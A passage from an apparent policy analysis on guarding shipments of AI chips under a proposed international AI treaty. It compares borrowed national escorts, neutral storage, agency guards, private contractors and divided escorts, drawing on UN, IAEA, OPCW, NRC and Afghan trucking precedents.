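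Escorts from a neutral state might follow their own government's orders instead of the CTB's. In August 2014, Syrian rebels on the Golan Heights surrounded Filipino soldiers serving in a UN force. The Philippine government said the force's Indian commander told them to hand over their weapons, but the UN denied that he gave that order. The soldiers consulted their superiors in the Philippines, refused to give up their weapons and escaped during the night. A chip crew that received conflicting orders at a roadblock might be safer obeying its own government, but the CTB would no longer control the shipment.

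Lenders also set limits, known as caveats, on what their troops may do. Swiss law bars Swiss soldiers from combat operations to enforce peace, and normally requires parliament to approve an armed mission that involves more than 100 soldiers or lasts longer than three weeks. A Swiss guard force of 360 would need that vote, which would reduce the advantage of speed. Lenders also have reason to be cautious because their own courts may hold them liable for what their troops do. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom its peacekeepers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica in 1995, even though the peacekeepers had served under the UN.

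A state that lends escorts may also withdraw them when the work gets dangerous. In April 1994 Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers who had been sent to protect the prime minister, and Belgium took its whole contingent home within two weeks. Austria, a neutral country, withdrew about 380 soldiers, more than a third of the Golan force, in June 2013 after fighting reached a crossing there. Even in the Korean commission, the lending state decided whether its officers stayed. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* records that Sweden planned to propose a joint withdrawal from the ports in June 1956, and to pull back its own officers if the other members refused.

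The losses on a chip route would probably be smaller, but a sudden departure could leave ten convoys, carrying up to 10,000 chips, without guards. The CTB could ask each lender to declare its caveats before the first trip and to give 90 days' notice of withdrawal. The lender should also promise to finish any journey it has started, which is a fairly small commitment because trips last about three days. A second lender could keep a unit on standby, though it might hesitate to step in if the first had withdrawn because its soldiers came under fire.

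### Chips stored on neutral soil

A neutral state could also store the chips. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. The draft agreement does not require this. The owner could keep using its chips over a network until it withdrew, and the neutral state would then cut the connection.

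The neutral state might decide to keep the chips. In August 1914 Britain took over two battleships that its shipyards had built for the Ottoman Empire, because it wanted them for its own war. A political dispute could also lead the neutral state to withhold the chips. In 2018 Venezuela's government asked the Bank of England to return about 31 tonnes of gold but did not get it, and Britain soon recognised a rival president.

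Stored chips would also be more dangerous to lose than chips on a lorry, because they would already be installed and connected to power. At the speed the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in under three hours. They would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price. A country with AI ambitions might be tempted to take them, but one without such ambitions might be too weak to do what the plan requires. If the United States withdrew and demanded its chips back, a small state would have to refuse, perhaps with only China's promise of support.

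Spreading the chips over several countries would limit how many any one of them could take. Scher and colleagues list two other safeguards against withdrawal, which would also help against a dishonest neutral state. The first is a switch that lets the United States or China permanently shut down the other's chips. The second is a hardware lock that needs regular approval from several governments. With either safeguard, a neutral state that kept the chips might be unable to use them, though the country that had withdrawn would still have lost the use of them too.

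Moving 100,000 chips abroad would take 100 reference shipments, most of them across several borders. The neutral state would be the host on the last leg, so it should not supply the only witnesses. The United States and China would each need their own people at the final count.

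## Could an international agency guard the chips with its own staff?

If an international agency employed its own guards instead of relying on national soldiers, no defence ministry could recall the escort in the middle of a journey. The agency would pay the guards and could dismiss them, and they would normally promise to take no instructions from any government. States that would refuse an American or Chinese crew might also accept guards from an organisation they belonged to.

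UN peacekeepers wear blue helmets but belong to national armies, so they are not the UN's own staff. UN Guard Units are likewise contingents of soldiers or police that member states lend to protect UN people, premises and assets. The United Nations (2015) procedure for deploying them requires the host's consent and authorisation from the Security Council or General Assembly, and it allows them to escort convoys only when no alternative exists. A chip agency that borrowed a unit like this would have the usual problems with borrowed soldiers.

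### What inspectors may do

The main arms-control agencies employ inspectors but no convoy guards. IAEA inspectors examine records, measure nuclear material, install cameras and attach seals to containers. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. Inspectors may not operate a plant's equipment or give orders to its workers, so they have to ask for a container to be opened. If the numbers don't match, they report it to headquarters, and the agency's board can refer the state to the Security Council.

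The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the ban on those weapons, works in much the same way. Its inspectors count munitions, take samples and watch the owner destroy its stocks. They are unarmed, like the IAEA's.

Treaties give IAEA and OPCW staff immunities. A host's courts cannot try IAEA staff for their official acts. OPCW inspectors on a mission have much of the protection diplomats have, so the police may not arrest them or search their papers. The head of each agency can waive immunity. For a chip shipment, such rules would protect the witness and her notes but would not authorise her to block the lorry.

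International law leaves guarding to the state. Under a 2016 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which dates from 1980, responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". The IAEA publishes advice on guards and fences and sends experts if a government asks, but it has no guards to send. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the owner is likewise expected to store, move and destroy its weapons while inspectors verify. The host is also mainly responsible for the inspectors' safety. The United Nations' *Armed Private Security Companies* policy gives host governments primary responsibility for protecting UN organisations, with other states or the UN's own security staff considered only if the host is unwilling or unable.

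A chip agency modelled on the IAEA or the OPCW would therefore supply witnesses, and the host would supply the guards.

### Two versions of the draft treaty

An earlier version of the MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed a full international agency. The International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would have a conference of all member states, an Executive Council and a technical staff. This version accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In the later version, by Scher and colleagues, the parties do the monitoring and the CTB coordinates them.

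| | Version published with the book | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors consolidation | The ISIA | The parties, coordinated by the CTB |
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| How the Council decides | By majority | By consensus, and either member can veto CTB decisions |
| Condition in Article V for a transfer | The ISIA has had the chance to observe | The CTB has approved it, and inspectors have had the chance to observe |
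| Who pays | All parties | Members of the Executive Council |

In the book's version, agency employees would travel with the host's police, and if a crate went missing in China, the agency would tell Washington. In the later version, American officials could be the witnesses and report directly to their own government. Washington would get the news faster and find it easier to believe, but other countries would have more reason to trust an agency they had helped to pay for.

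The two versions also differ in how they handle a shortage of inspectors. Under the book's Article V, a shipment could leave unwatched if the ISIA had been offered the chance to watch but had nobody to send. (Another article requires the agency to authorise chip transfers, but presumes approval for those between treaty members.) The CTB could delay shipments by withholding approval until an inspector was free.

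Neither version of Article V provides for armed escorts. The head of the ISIA, like the head of the CTB, could try to set up a guard force as a new division. A majority of the ISIA's Council could probably approve it over American or Chinese objections, but the guards would still need each host's permission to enter with weapons.

The notes published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe the agency's oversight of smaller data centres as a confidence-building measure, which suggests monitoring more than guarding. For the later version, Scher and colleagues say they centralised only the functions they had to. They argue that a technical body can decide quickly if only a few states can overrule it, and that the rules are easier to change when fewer parties have to agree. These are reasonable arguments for a small CTB, but they have little to do with escorts. A body designed to take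 over as little as possible from its two leading members is unlikely to employ several hundred armed guards.

### The UN's first plan for a guard

In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte. Eleven days later, the UN's first secretary-general, Trygve Lie, asked for a permanent guard. Lie's report for the United Nations (1948) proposed 800 guards, with 300 permanent and 500 in reserve in their home countries. The UN would hire them as ordinary staff for at least two years, preferably fit men between 22 and 30 without dependents. The guard would cost up to $4 million.

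Lie's guards would have carried light weapons for personal defence and had no power of arrest. Their main task would have been to protect UN missions, but they could also have guarded places that both sides in a truce had agreed to leave alone. He argued that a state that admits a UN mission has implicitly agreed to let it bring its own protection. If guards did more than protect UN people and property, the state would have to consent to that too, and its law might require separate permits for their guns.

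Chips belong to companies and governments, so guarding them would go beyond protecting the agency's own people and property. Lie's reasoning implies that a host's consent to chip inspectors would not include consent to armed guards for the cargo. His plan met strong opposition, especially from the Soviet Union, and in 1949 the General Assembly approved a more modest Field Service to support missions with transport, communications and security.

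### UN guards in Iraq

The nearest precedent for an agency's armed guards is the UN Guards Contingent in Iraq. In the spring of 1991 the Iraqi army crushed a Kurdish uprising, and huge numbers of Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran. American, British, French and Dutch troops protected a zone in the north, but their governments did not want to keep them there. The UN needed to persuade the refugees that they could safely go home, but Iraq's government would have refused to accept a UN army.

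Iraq had rejected the Security Council's resolution on the refugees but agreed to talk. In *Lettre datée du 30 mai 1991*, Pérez de Cuéllar (1991) sent the Council the resulting memorandum on humanitarian aid and an annex on the guards dated 25 May. The annex allowed up to 500 guards in Iraq, with no more than 150 in any one region. They could move freely between the UN's offices, transit centres and relay stations, and Iraq would appoint a liaison officer at each centre. The memorandum stated that nothing in it affected Iraq's sovereignty. Both texts expired on 31 December unless renewed.

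The Iraqi authorities were to supply the guards' weapons, which could only be pistols or revolvers. The UN had to approve the make, model, calibre and ammunition, and the two sides did not expect every guard to be armed. Iraq could accept the guards more easily because it knew exactly what they carried. But guards who get their guns from the host country can hardly protect a cargo from that country. The host could also delay delivering the pistols, as it might delay a visa.

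The first ten guards reached the northern city of Dohuk on 19 May, before anyone had signed the annex. They normally protected the UN building in Geneva and came from Switzerland, France, Portugal, Algeria, Mauritius and Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 U.N. Guards Take Up Posts in North Iraq* (1991). They carried handcuffs but no guns. "I think the best arm is the U.N. flag," said Staffan de Mistura, the chief UN representative in the north. Kurdish guerrillas with AK-47 rifles walked through the city the same day, and de Mistura conceded that his men could do little about them. Another UN official, Bernt Bernander, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the guards were not police and would have no power to investigate.

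The contingent grew quickly because the UN used people it already had. It reached 500 that summer with personnel from the UN's offices in New York, Geneva, Vienna and Kenya, according to the Czech Armed Forces. Governments also supplied people, including 320 Czech and Slovak soldiers who took part in the mission.

The guards protected UN offices, depots and relief convoys, and attackers soon targeted the guards themselves. In July 1992 somebody shot a Fijian guard dead in his bed in the Kurdish north, and a colleague woke in time to see a figure running from the room. The Independent called it the latest in a series of violent incidents involving the lightly armed guards. In another incident, a gunman fired from close range at a uniformed guard outside a Baghdad hotel that UN weapons inspectors were using (The Independent). A pistol would have been little help to the Fijian guard while he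 slept, and adding more guards with pistols would not have changed that.

The agreement with Baghdad had expired a few weeks before the Fijian's death, and Iraq did not sign a new one until October. In May 1993 the UN flew out 50 guards and expected the other 186 to leave by mid-June. Officials blamed a lack of funds (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Begins Pullout of Guards in Iraq*). But a smaller contingent stayed in the north for years.

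The contingent shows that an international organisation can put its own guards on a sovereign state's roads within weeks, if that state agrees and someone else has already recruited the guards. It is weaker evidence that such guards can protect chips. Iraq had just lost a war, and allied aircraft patrolled the north while the guards were there. The guards were also protecting food and medicine, which the Iraqi government had less reason to steal than a great power would have to steal chips.

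The UN has since written strict rules for arming its own security staff, including convoy escorts. Its *Arming of Security Personnel* (2016) allows them to be armed only when host forces, borrowed units and private guards are unavailable or inadequate. The UN's security chief must approve each person by name, along with the weapon, the area and the period, and local officials may recommend arming someone for no more than three months at a time. Local law and any status agreement still apply. An investigation follows every shot fired outside a training range. Three months would be long enough for many chip journeys, but these rules are meant for protecting people, so a chip agency would have to write others for protecting cargo.

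### Inspectors under fire

OPCW teams have twice come under serious threat in Syria while relying on others for their safety. In May 2014, one team was investigating reports of chlorine attacks on villages in Hama province. The government had promised to protect the team in government-controlled areas, and both the government and the main opposition group had agreed to a ceasefire for the visit. On 27 May, the convoy crossed into opposition territory on its way to Kafr Zita. A roadside bomb hit the leading vehicle, and gunmen opened fire and briefly held some of the team. The opposition group that had agreed to the visit helped get them released.

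Everyone survived, but the inspectors did not reach the village. They interviewed witnesses outside Syria and concluded that somebody had used chlorine there. Investigators can sometimes work that way after an attack because witnesses remember what they saw and doctors keep records. If chips went missing, interviews might establish that a lorry had stopped, but somebody would still have to find and count the crates.

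In the second case, OPCW inspectors did not enter the Syrian town of Douma until 21 April 2018, two weeks after a suspected chemical attack there on 7 April. Their team had arrived in Damascus within a week of the suspected attack, but Syrian and Russian officials told it that security problems remained. On 17 April a UN security team went ahead to look at two sites. It left the first when a crowd gathered, and at the second it came under small-arms fire and somebody set off an explosive.

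A delay like the one at Douma would last longer than 11.7 days, the minimum time 1,000 stolen H100s would need to reach the training limit. The Syrian cases happened in a war zone, and a road in Texas or Guangdong would be much safer. But a host could still claim that a road there was unsafe, and an agency without its own security staff would find it hard to dispute the claim.

Armed agency guards might have helped the UN team at Douma leave safely. They could not have made the town safe to inspect, because that would have taken enough soldiers to control several streets. A few guards with pistols could probably have done little against the bomb and ambush at Kafr Zita.

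### Hiring people whom everyone accepts

The best argument for agency escorts is that many states would help run the agency. Nearly every country belongs to the OPCW, for example. A government in Kenya or Brazil could tell its parliament that the escorts worked for an organisation in which it had a vote. That might matter a lot on transit routes, where few voters would welcome American or Chinese personnel. But a member government may still not believe a report it dislikes. Syria and Russia both belong to the OPCW, and both rejected its finding that there were reasonable grounds to believe chlorine had been used as a weapon in Douma.

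The agency would also have to hire people whom its members trusted. Its guards might include Americans and Chinese, and each government would suspect the other's citizens of reporting home. The suspicion would be reasonable. UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used its work to spy on Iraq. The Security Council replaced it that December with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Employing staff directly makes spying harder to organise but can't guarantee their loyalty.

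Governments also vet their own citizens who work for international agencies. From 1953 the United States ran loyalty checks on Americans working for the UN, until a federal court ruled against the programme in 1986. China would probably want some say over which Chinese citizens joined a chip agency, and the United States would then wonder whether they worked for the agency or for China.

Hosts can usually reject individual inspectors as well. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency proposes names and the state has 30 days to reply. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this power. A state can remove an inspector from the list in advance, but once it receives notice of an inspection, it cannot remove an accepted inspector from the team.

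The version of the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a stricter rule for inspections of suspected secret sites. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, and the agency keeps lists of acceptable people. Applying the same rule to escorts would produce crews that neither side could call biased, but suitable guards would be harder to find. An agency that wanted 360 guards and a fifth more in reserve would need 432 people. If Washington and Beijing each independently rejected one candidate in five, the agency would have to recruit 675 candidates to fill those places.

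The agency would have to recruit and train its guards within the draft's 120 days. The UN Secretariat aims to fill a single advertised post in that time and has often missed the target. The IAEA already existed when the main nuclear treaty came into force, but no comparable body exists for AI, as the notes to the book's version acknowledge. The OPCW started inspecting about a month after the chemical weapons treaty took effect in April 1997, but only because a preparatory commission had spent four years hiring, training and writing manuals.

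The agency could find witnesses more easily than armed guards. About 60 witnesses on duty at a time could cover ten convoys, and the agency could borrow inspectors from other organisations while it recruited its own. The slower timetable in the draft's appendix gives the smallest clusters up to two years, so the agency could use its own staff for many of the later shipments. Armed guards would probably take longer to put in place, since the agency would also need weapons, instructors and permission from every state on the route.

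### What the founding treaty would have to say

International law does not prevent states from giving an agency armed guards. The CTB could argue that its task of supervising transfers implies a power to hire them, much as Lie argued from the UN Charter. But a host state that opposed the guards would dispute this just when they were needed, so the treaty should grant the power expressly and state whether the guards protect only the agency's staff or the chips too.

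The same treaty should contain the host's consent and a list of permitted weapons, which the agency would buy and store itself. Each state would have 30 days to object to guards on the roster, but could not remove an accepted guard from a particular shipment. The host's consent should last until any journey already under way has finished. The guards would need the power to keep people away from the crates without shooting, for instance by locking the container or blocking a door, and could fire only to protect life.

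The treaty would also have to settle who could put a guard on trial, because an agency has no criminal courts. An army can court-martial a soldier who kills a motorist, but an agency can only dismiss a guard and waive immunity. The host country could prosecute after a waiver, a risk the United States might refuse to accept for an American guard in China. Without a waiver, prosecution would fall to the guard's home country, which might have no law covering a killing abroad. Each member state would therefore have to extend its criminal law to its own citizens in the guard force. The agency would also need a fund to compensate victims.

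The United States and China might accept all this for routes through other countries, where a small armed crew could protect the witnesses from robbers until the local police arrived. They would have much less reason to accept it at home, where their own police could deal with robbers better and a few hundred agency guards could not stop either government from taking the chips.

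## Can private contractors be trusted with the job?

An international agency would need months to recruit guards, but security companies already employ them. These companies escort cash, gold and medicines every day and could probably start on chips within weeks. A host country might also mind them less than foreign soldiers, since it can cancel a company's licence without insulting another government. But companies work for money, and a shipment of chips is valuable enough that a company might be tempted to help divert it.

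### Private guards for bomb material

The best argument for contractors is that the United States already lets companies use private guards to ship material that could be used in nuclear bombs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the civilian nuclear industry, sets the conditions in *Transportation physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* (eCFR). They apply to shipments of about 5 kilograms or more of highly enriched uranium, or 2 kilograms or more of plutonium.

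The NRC requires seven armed escorts for a road shipment, with at least two in the cargo vehicle. The cargo travels either in an armoured car with three escort vehicles, or in a theft-resistant lorry that the crew can immobilise, with two. The guards carry handguns, shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, and requalify every year. They call a control centre at least every half hour, and the company must alert the police at once if they miss a call. Three guards watch the cargo compartment at every stop. Trains also need seven escorts, while ships and cargo aircraft need two. The NRC approves the security arrangements in advance.

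These guards have to hold off attackers until the police arrive. They may use deadly force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to defend themselves or others. They aren't required to shoot a thief who threatens nobody, even if he is leaving with plutonium. At seven guards per convoy, ten simultaneous chip shipments would need 70 guards on duty, or 210 to cover three shifts.

In 1974 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider whether it needed its own guard force. The commission's *Security Agency Study* (1976) compared a hypothetical federal force with private guards, assuming that the private guards' screening and training had been improved. It found no significant difference on 13 of 16 criteria, including fitness, alertness, motivation, weapons and arrest powers. The other three were how well guards followed requirements, who controlled them in a crisis, and how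 they fitted into a plant's normal work. The commission's staff thought the arguments might slightly favour private guards at plants, but saw no clear overall advantage for either.

Their main reason was that regulations can demand the same fitness, training and discipline from any guard, regardless of employer. They also expected guards of equal quality to cost about the same. For shipments, they concluded that well-qualified private escorts could be as effective in practice as federal ones. The biggest obstacle was that private escorts had to obey the gun laws of every state they crossed and could not carry automatic rifles without new federal legislation. In 2005 Congress gave the NRC power to override some of those laws.

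The study compared hypothetical guard forces, and the NRC had reason not to want the job. The agency had 2,250 staff, and guarding the industry it expected would have taken about 6,000 people, although shipments alone would have needed fewer than 500. Congress's auditors examined existing guards the following year. Keller (1977), in *Security at Nuclear Powerplants, at Best, Inadequate*, reported that security could be inadequate at all six plants the auditors visited. A summary of the audit, GAO's *Security at nuclear powerplants*, called the guard forces "generally ineffective and inefficient".

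Stricter rules did not end such problems. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium. A private company guarded the site. Federal investigators later found that its guards had received a security test and its answers in advance. This shows that strict rules are weak evidence of good guarding, though not that government guards would have done better.

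### Where a guard's powers come from

A private guard has the same right of self-defence as anyone else. A licence lets him work as a guard and carry certain weapons, but normally gives him no wider right to shoot. But governments can delegate some of their own powers to guards. Licensed guards in South Carolina can arrest people on the property they protect, much as a sheriff's deputy could. The Energy Department can give its contractors' guards arrest powers, and its rule on using deadly force against nuclear thieves also covers them.

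Without delegated powers, a guard takes a legal risk whenever he grabs someone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 1976 that a police officer may use force to make an arrest if he reasonably believes a serious crime has occurred, while a private guard is protected only if one actually has. A guard who wrestled an innocent mechanic to the ground could face a lawsuit that a police officer would win.

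A licence or delegated power normally stops at the border of the state that granted it. American nuclear rules take this into account. Two armed escorts accompany exported material until it is unloaded abroad and the buyer's agents take over, but the escorts may hand their weapons to the local authorities on foreign soil. A state can also require guards for foreign cargo passing through its territory. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Physical Protection for Transient Shipments*, a foreign cargo of bomb material that stops at an American port on its way elsewhere must have armed guards while it is there.

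In China, armed contractors would not be independent of the host government, because regulations in force since 2010 require any company that provides armed escorts to be at least 51 per cent state-owned. Washington would have no reason to trust such a crew more than the Chinese police, even if China called it private.

### Four years in India

Private guards have a good record against pirates. Shipowners began hiring them in large numbers around 2011 to guard against Somali pirates, who are not known to have hijacked any ship with armed guards on board. But many ports restrict weapons, so security companies kept guns and guards on offshore vessels known as floating armouries and transferred them to passing merchant ships.

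One of these vessels was the *Seaman Guard Ohio*, which belonged to an American company, AdvanFort, and was registered in Sierra Leone. On 12 October 2013 the Indian coast guard intercepted it off Tamil Nadu, where it was waiting for fuel and food. Police seized 35 guns and 5,682 rounds of ammunition and arrested the 35 guards and crew. They also charged a man who had set out in a fishing boat with food for the crew but failed to find the ship. A judge called the charge, conspiring to keep prohibited weapons, "startling", according to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments.

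That judge, at the Madras High Court, dismissed the weapons charges in 2014. India's Supreme Court restored them in 2015, because the men had not shown licences for the guns and only a trial could settle the facts (CMI Database). In January 2016 a trial court sentenced all 35 men to five years in prison. Of the 35, 12 were Indian and the other 23 were Ukrainian, Estonian or British, according to DW's *India frees crew from US anti-piracy ship* (2017).

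The Madras High Court acquitted them on 27 November 2017. Its judgment, *Dudnik Valentyn vs The Inspector Of Police* (2017), held that India's arms law did not apply because it exempts weapons that are part of a ship's ordinary equipment, and guns were ordinary equipment for an anti-piracy vessel. The court also accepted that the ship had stopped because it needed supplies, and found that prosecutors had not proved the ship was in Indian waters. The men admitted that they had no Indian licence but argued that they could not get a licence in every country.

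The guards had broken no law by having the guns, but it took them four years to establish this, and they spent nearly two of those years in prison after the trial. A chip escort would be at greater legal risk on land, where there is no exemption for a ship's equipment and no doubt about whose territory the lorry is in. Private guards also would not normally have the immunity that the *Enrica Lexie* marines had. Even if a court eventually freed the guards, the chips would have lost their protection in the meantime.

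### Buying safe passage

The US military left the protection of its supplies in Afghanistan to trucking companies. A $2.16 billion contract, divided among eight companies, covered more than 70 per cent of the goods that reached American troops in the field. It made each company "responsible for all security", normally without a military escort. Democratic staff in Congress investigated what happened on the roads for the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs' report *Warlord, Inc* (2010), using 31 interviews and more than 25,000 pages of documents.

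The truckers paid local strongmen, who supplied guards and controlled the roads. Between Kabul and Kandahar, a strongman known as Commander Ruhullah charged up to $1,500 a truck. He said he guarded about 3,500 trucks a month, which would bring in as much as $63 million a year. In Uruzgan province, another strongman, Matiullah Khan, charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a truck. Companies that refused to pay thought they were more likely to be attacked, and some suspected Ruhullah's own men of attacking them.

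Some truckers also believed that part of the money went to the Taliban. The staff found no direct evidence of this, and Ruhullah denied it, saying he had lost 450 men in a year. But two companies that used the security firm he worked with lost only 13 trucks in about 25,000 missions, which looks suspiciously low, while others reported many casualties. He may have paid off the insurgents, or a convoy with several hundred guards may have been a difficult target.

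Paying made sense for a trucking company. It was responsible for delivering the cargo, a burnt truck cost far more than the toll, and no military manager had ever watched a convoy on the road. The Pentagon refused one company's request to cover the cost of "special security", but the company still had to deliver. The arrangement supplied nearly all the American bases and kept American soldiers off the roads. It also gave the strongmen a reason to keep those roads dangerous, because they would have lost their business if the roads were safe.

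A contractor paid for getting chips to their destination would have an incentive to pay local strongmen for safe passage. At $3,000 a lorry, the toll for two lorries would be about 0.02 per cent of the value of the $31 million load. A strongman who learned what the crates held would ask for much more, and might want to be paid in chips. If the contract paid for each lorry that arrived, the contractor could give him three servers, report them as damaged and still be paid in full. The treaty body should therefore pay for each serial number that witnesses confirm at the destination.

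If every chip arrived, paying an armed group a cash toll would do less harm to a chip treaty than it did to the war effort in Afghanistan, where the money may have reached the enemy. But the group would still learn when valuable cargo was coming, and it could use the money to buy weapons and seize the next load. This danger is serious mainly in transit states with weak police.

### The price of an inside job

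Three servers from the reference shipment are worth $750,000, or about 20 years' pay for the typical American security guard, who earned roughly $38,000 in 2024. Specialist armed guards earn more, and a smuggler would pay less than the full price, but even a tenth of that price for one evening's work would equal about two years of the typical guard's pay.

Employees of American cash companies have stolen similar sums. In October 1997 David Ghantt, a vault supervisor at Loomis Fargo in North Carolina who earned $8.15 an hour, drove away with about $17 million in a company van. Police caught him five months later and recovered most of the money. He was at least the third insider to take more than $15 million from an American cash company that year. The risk of prison did not deter any of the three, all of whom were later imprisoned.

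Higher pay would make guards harder to bribe, but no realistic wage comes close to the value of the load. Limiting what one guard can do alone is more practical. The company could tell guards the route only on the day of the shipment and never leave a guard alone with the crates. The treaty body could also pay guards who report a bribe offer at least as much as they were offered. Some guards would invent offers to collect the reward, so it should pay only if investigators can confirm that the offer was made.

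To deter the company itself, the treaty could require it to post a bond, money that it forfeits if it breaks its duties. Suppose the company can sell stolen chips at full price and keep the proceeds even if caught. If investigators trace a share *p* of such thefts to the company, the bond must exceed the value of the stolen chips divided by *p*.

| Share of thefts traced to the company | Bond needed to deter theft of 24 chips | Bond needed to deter theft of 1,000 chips |
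|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.5 million | $62.5 million |
| 20% | $3.75 million | $156 million |
| 10% | $7.5 million | $313 million |

A large security company could probably post $3.75 million for each trip, but few could post $156 million for each of ten simultaneous trips, or nearly $1.6 billion in total. The treaty body would also have to be able to collect the money. Several of the main contractors in Afghanistan owned no trucks and had only a handful of staff there, and a company like that could go bankrupt and leave nothing to collect.

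Perversely, a large bond raises the toll a contractor would pay a gang for safe passage. Suppose a contractor earns $200,000 for a delivery and sees a 5 per cent chance that a gang will take the load. Without a bond, safe passage is worth up to $10,000 to the contractor. If losing the load would also forfeit a $62.5 million bond, safe passage is worth up to $3.1 million. The treaty could let contractors keep the bond after a genuine robbery, but then a dishonest contractor would stage one. A better rule would suspend the bond if the contractor reported a threat before departure and waited for the host's police to clear the road.

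Insurance pays the owner after a loss, but it does not bring back the chips, and it can make a company less careful unless the company bears part of the loss itself. Cargo policies also commonly exclude confiscation by a government, which is one of the main risks here. Insurers can still help by refusing to cover a trip with a badly chosen route or untrained guards.

Owners may also spend too little on guards. The Congressional Research Service's *Guarding America* found that 87 per cent of guards at critical infrastructure in the United States worked in the private sector. It left open whether owners had hired and trained them to a standard that matched the sites' value to society. A chip owner would likewise pay to protect $31 million of hardware, but others would bear most of the damage to the treaty if the chips were stolen. The treaty body should therefore set the standard for guards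 and pay for any protection the owner would not have bought.

### Pressure from home

A bond is no use against a government that wants the chips, because the government can secretly repay the company for losing it. It can also threaten the company. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The US government can withhold government contracts from an American company, or impose sanctions that cut a foreign one off from dollar payments. The host can threaten to cancel the company's licence.

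Hiring a company from a neutral country would not remove this risk. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold coding machines to more than 120 governments, many of which bought them partly because Switzerland was neutral. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The customers did not find out for decades.

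The treaty could require contractors to disclose their owners and main customers, and bar those that depend on the United States or China. But that would exclude many of the biggest and most experienced companies, and a contractor could still hide its owners, as the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG did. Washington and Beijing would do better to assume that a contractor might obey its home government, and to have witnesses from both countries watch it.

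### Codes of conduct

In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the Montreux Document on private military and security companies. It restates the legal duties of the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where the company is based. It also recommends practices such as checking a company's past conduct, training its guards and licensing its weapons. The document is not binding and was written for armed conflicts, so on a peaceful chip route it would serve mainly as a checklist.

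An industry code followed in 2010. It limits the use of firearms to roughly the same cases as the UN's Basic Principles. Since 2013 the International Code of Conduct Association, run by governments, companies and civil society groups, has certified and monitored its members and handled complaints. Its strongest penalty is expulsion. More than 700 companies had signed the code by 2013, but only about 135 became founding members of the association, apparently because many were more willing to sign the code than to be supervised.

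Expulsion matters more when customers insist on membership, as the US State Department has done for its main contracts to protect diplomats. The UN's 2012 guidelines also require armed contractors to have signed the code, hold local licences and vet their guards, and the UN hires them only as a last resort. Vetting can reveal a criminal record or large debts but cannot predict who will run up debts later, so a chip treaty should repeat the checks.

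There is little good evidence that any of this changes how guards behave. Companies that join the association may have been more careful to begin with, so a clean record among members would not prove that membership works. Criminal law has a mixed record. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, but President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

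The Afghan contract is a clearer case of rules having little effect. In 2008 Congress ordered the Pentagon to regulate private guards in war zones, and from July 2009 Pentagon rules required it to keep track of their weapons and investigate shootings. The House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs found that Ruhullah had never heard of these rules. His men used heavy machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades, although contractors were supposed to carry nothing more powerful than an AK-47. Most of the main contractors used him, some apparently without knowing it. One contractor named two different sets of guards to the military in the same month.

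The subcommittee's staff recommended that the Pentagon take direct responsibility for the guards and send its own people on unannounced trips with the convoys. The State Department had done something similar in Iraq after Nisour Square, putting its own agents and cameras in Blackwater's convoys. Violence in Iraq was falling at the time, so the effect is hard to judge. For chips, the treaty body could hire the guards itself and forbid subcontracting without its approval, and the witnesses on board would notice if the lorry stopped to pay a toll.

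## Can the work be divided among several escorts?

A treaty can divide a journey among several escorts. When governments took chemical weapons out of Syria in 2014 and uranium out of Venezuela in 2026, the host country's forces guarded the road, international inspectors checked the cargo, and foreign ships carried it away. Each party did the part for which it had the legal power or the equipment. But dividing the work creates handovers, and a party that has lost some of the cargo can claim that nothing was missing when it passed the cargo on.

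### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Western governments blamed the Syrian government, which blamed the rebels. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons by the middle of 2014. Security Council Resolution 2118 made the plan binding. It required Syria to give OPCW and UN staff unrestricted access, and it allowed other states to take and transport the weapons, which the Chemical Weapons Convention would otherwise have forbidden. A chip treaty needs a similar exemption for transport, so that nobody can call a lorry full of declared chips an illegal cluster.

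Syria had to pack the chemicals and get them safely to the port of Latakia, where international forces took over, according to PBS NewsHour's *First chemical weapons leave Syria* (2014). Syrian forces guarded the road. Other governments lent equipment, including Russian armoured lorries, American satellite trackers and Chinese cameras. At the port, staff of the OPCW-UN Joint Mission verified the chemicals before dockers loaded them onto Danish and Norwegian cargo ships.

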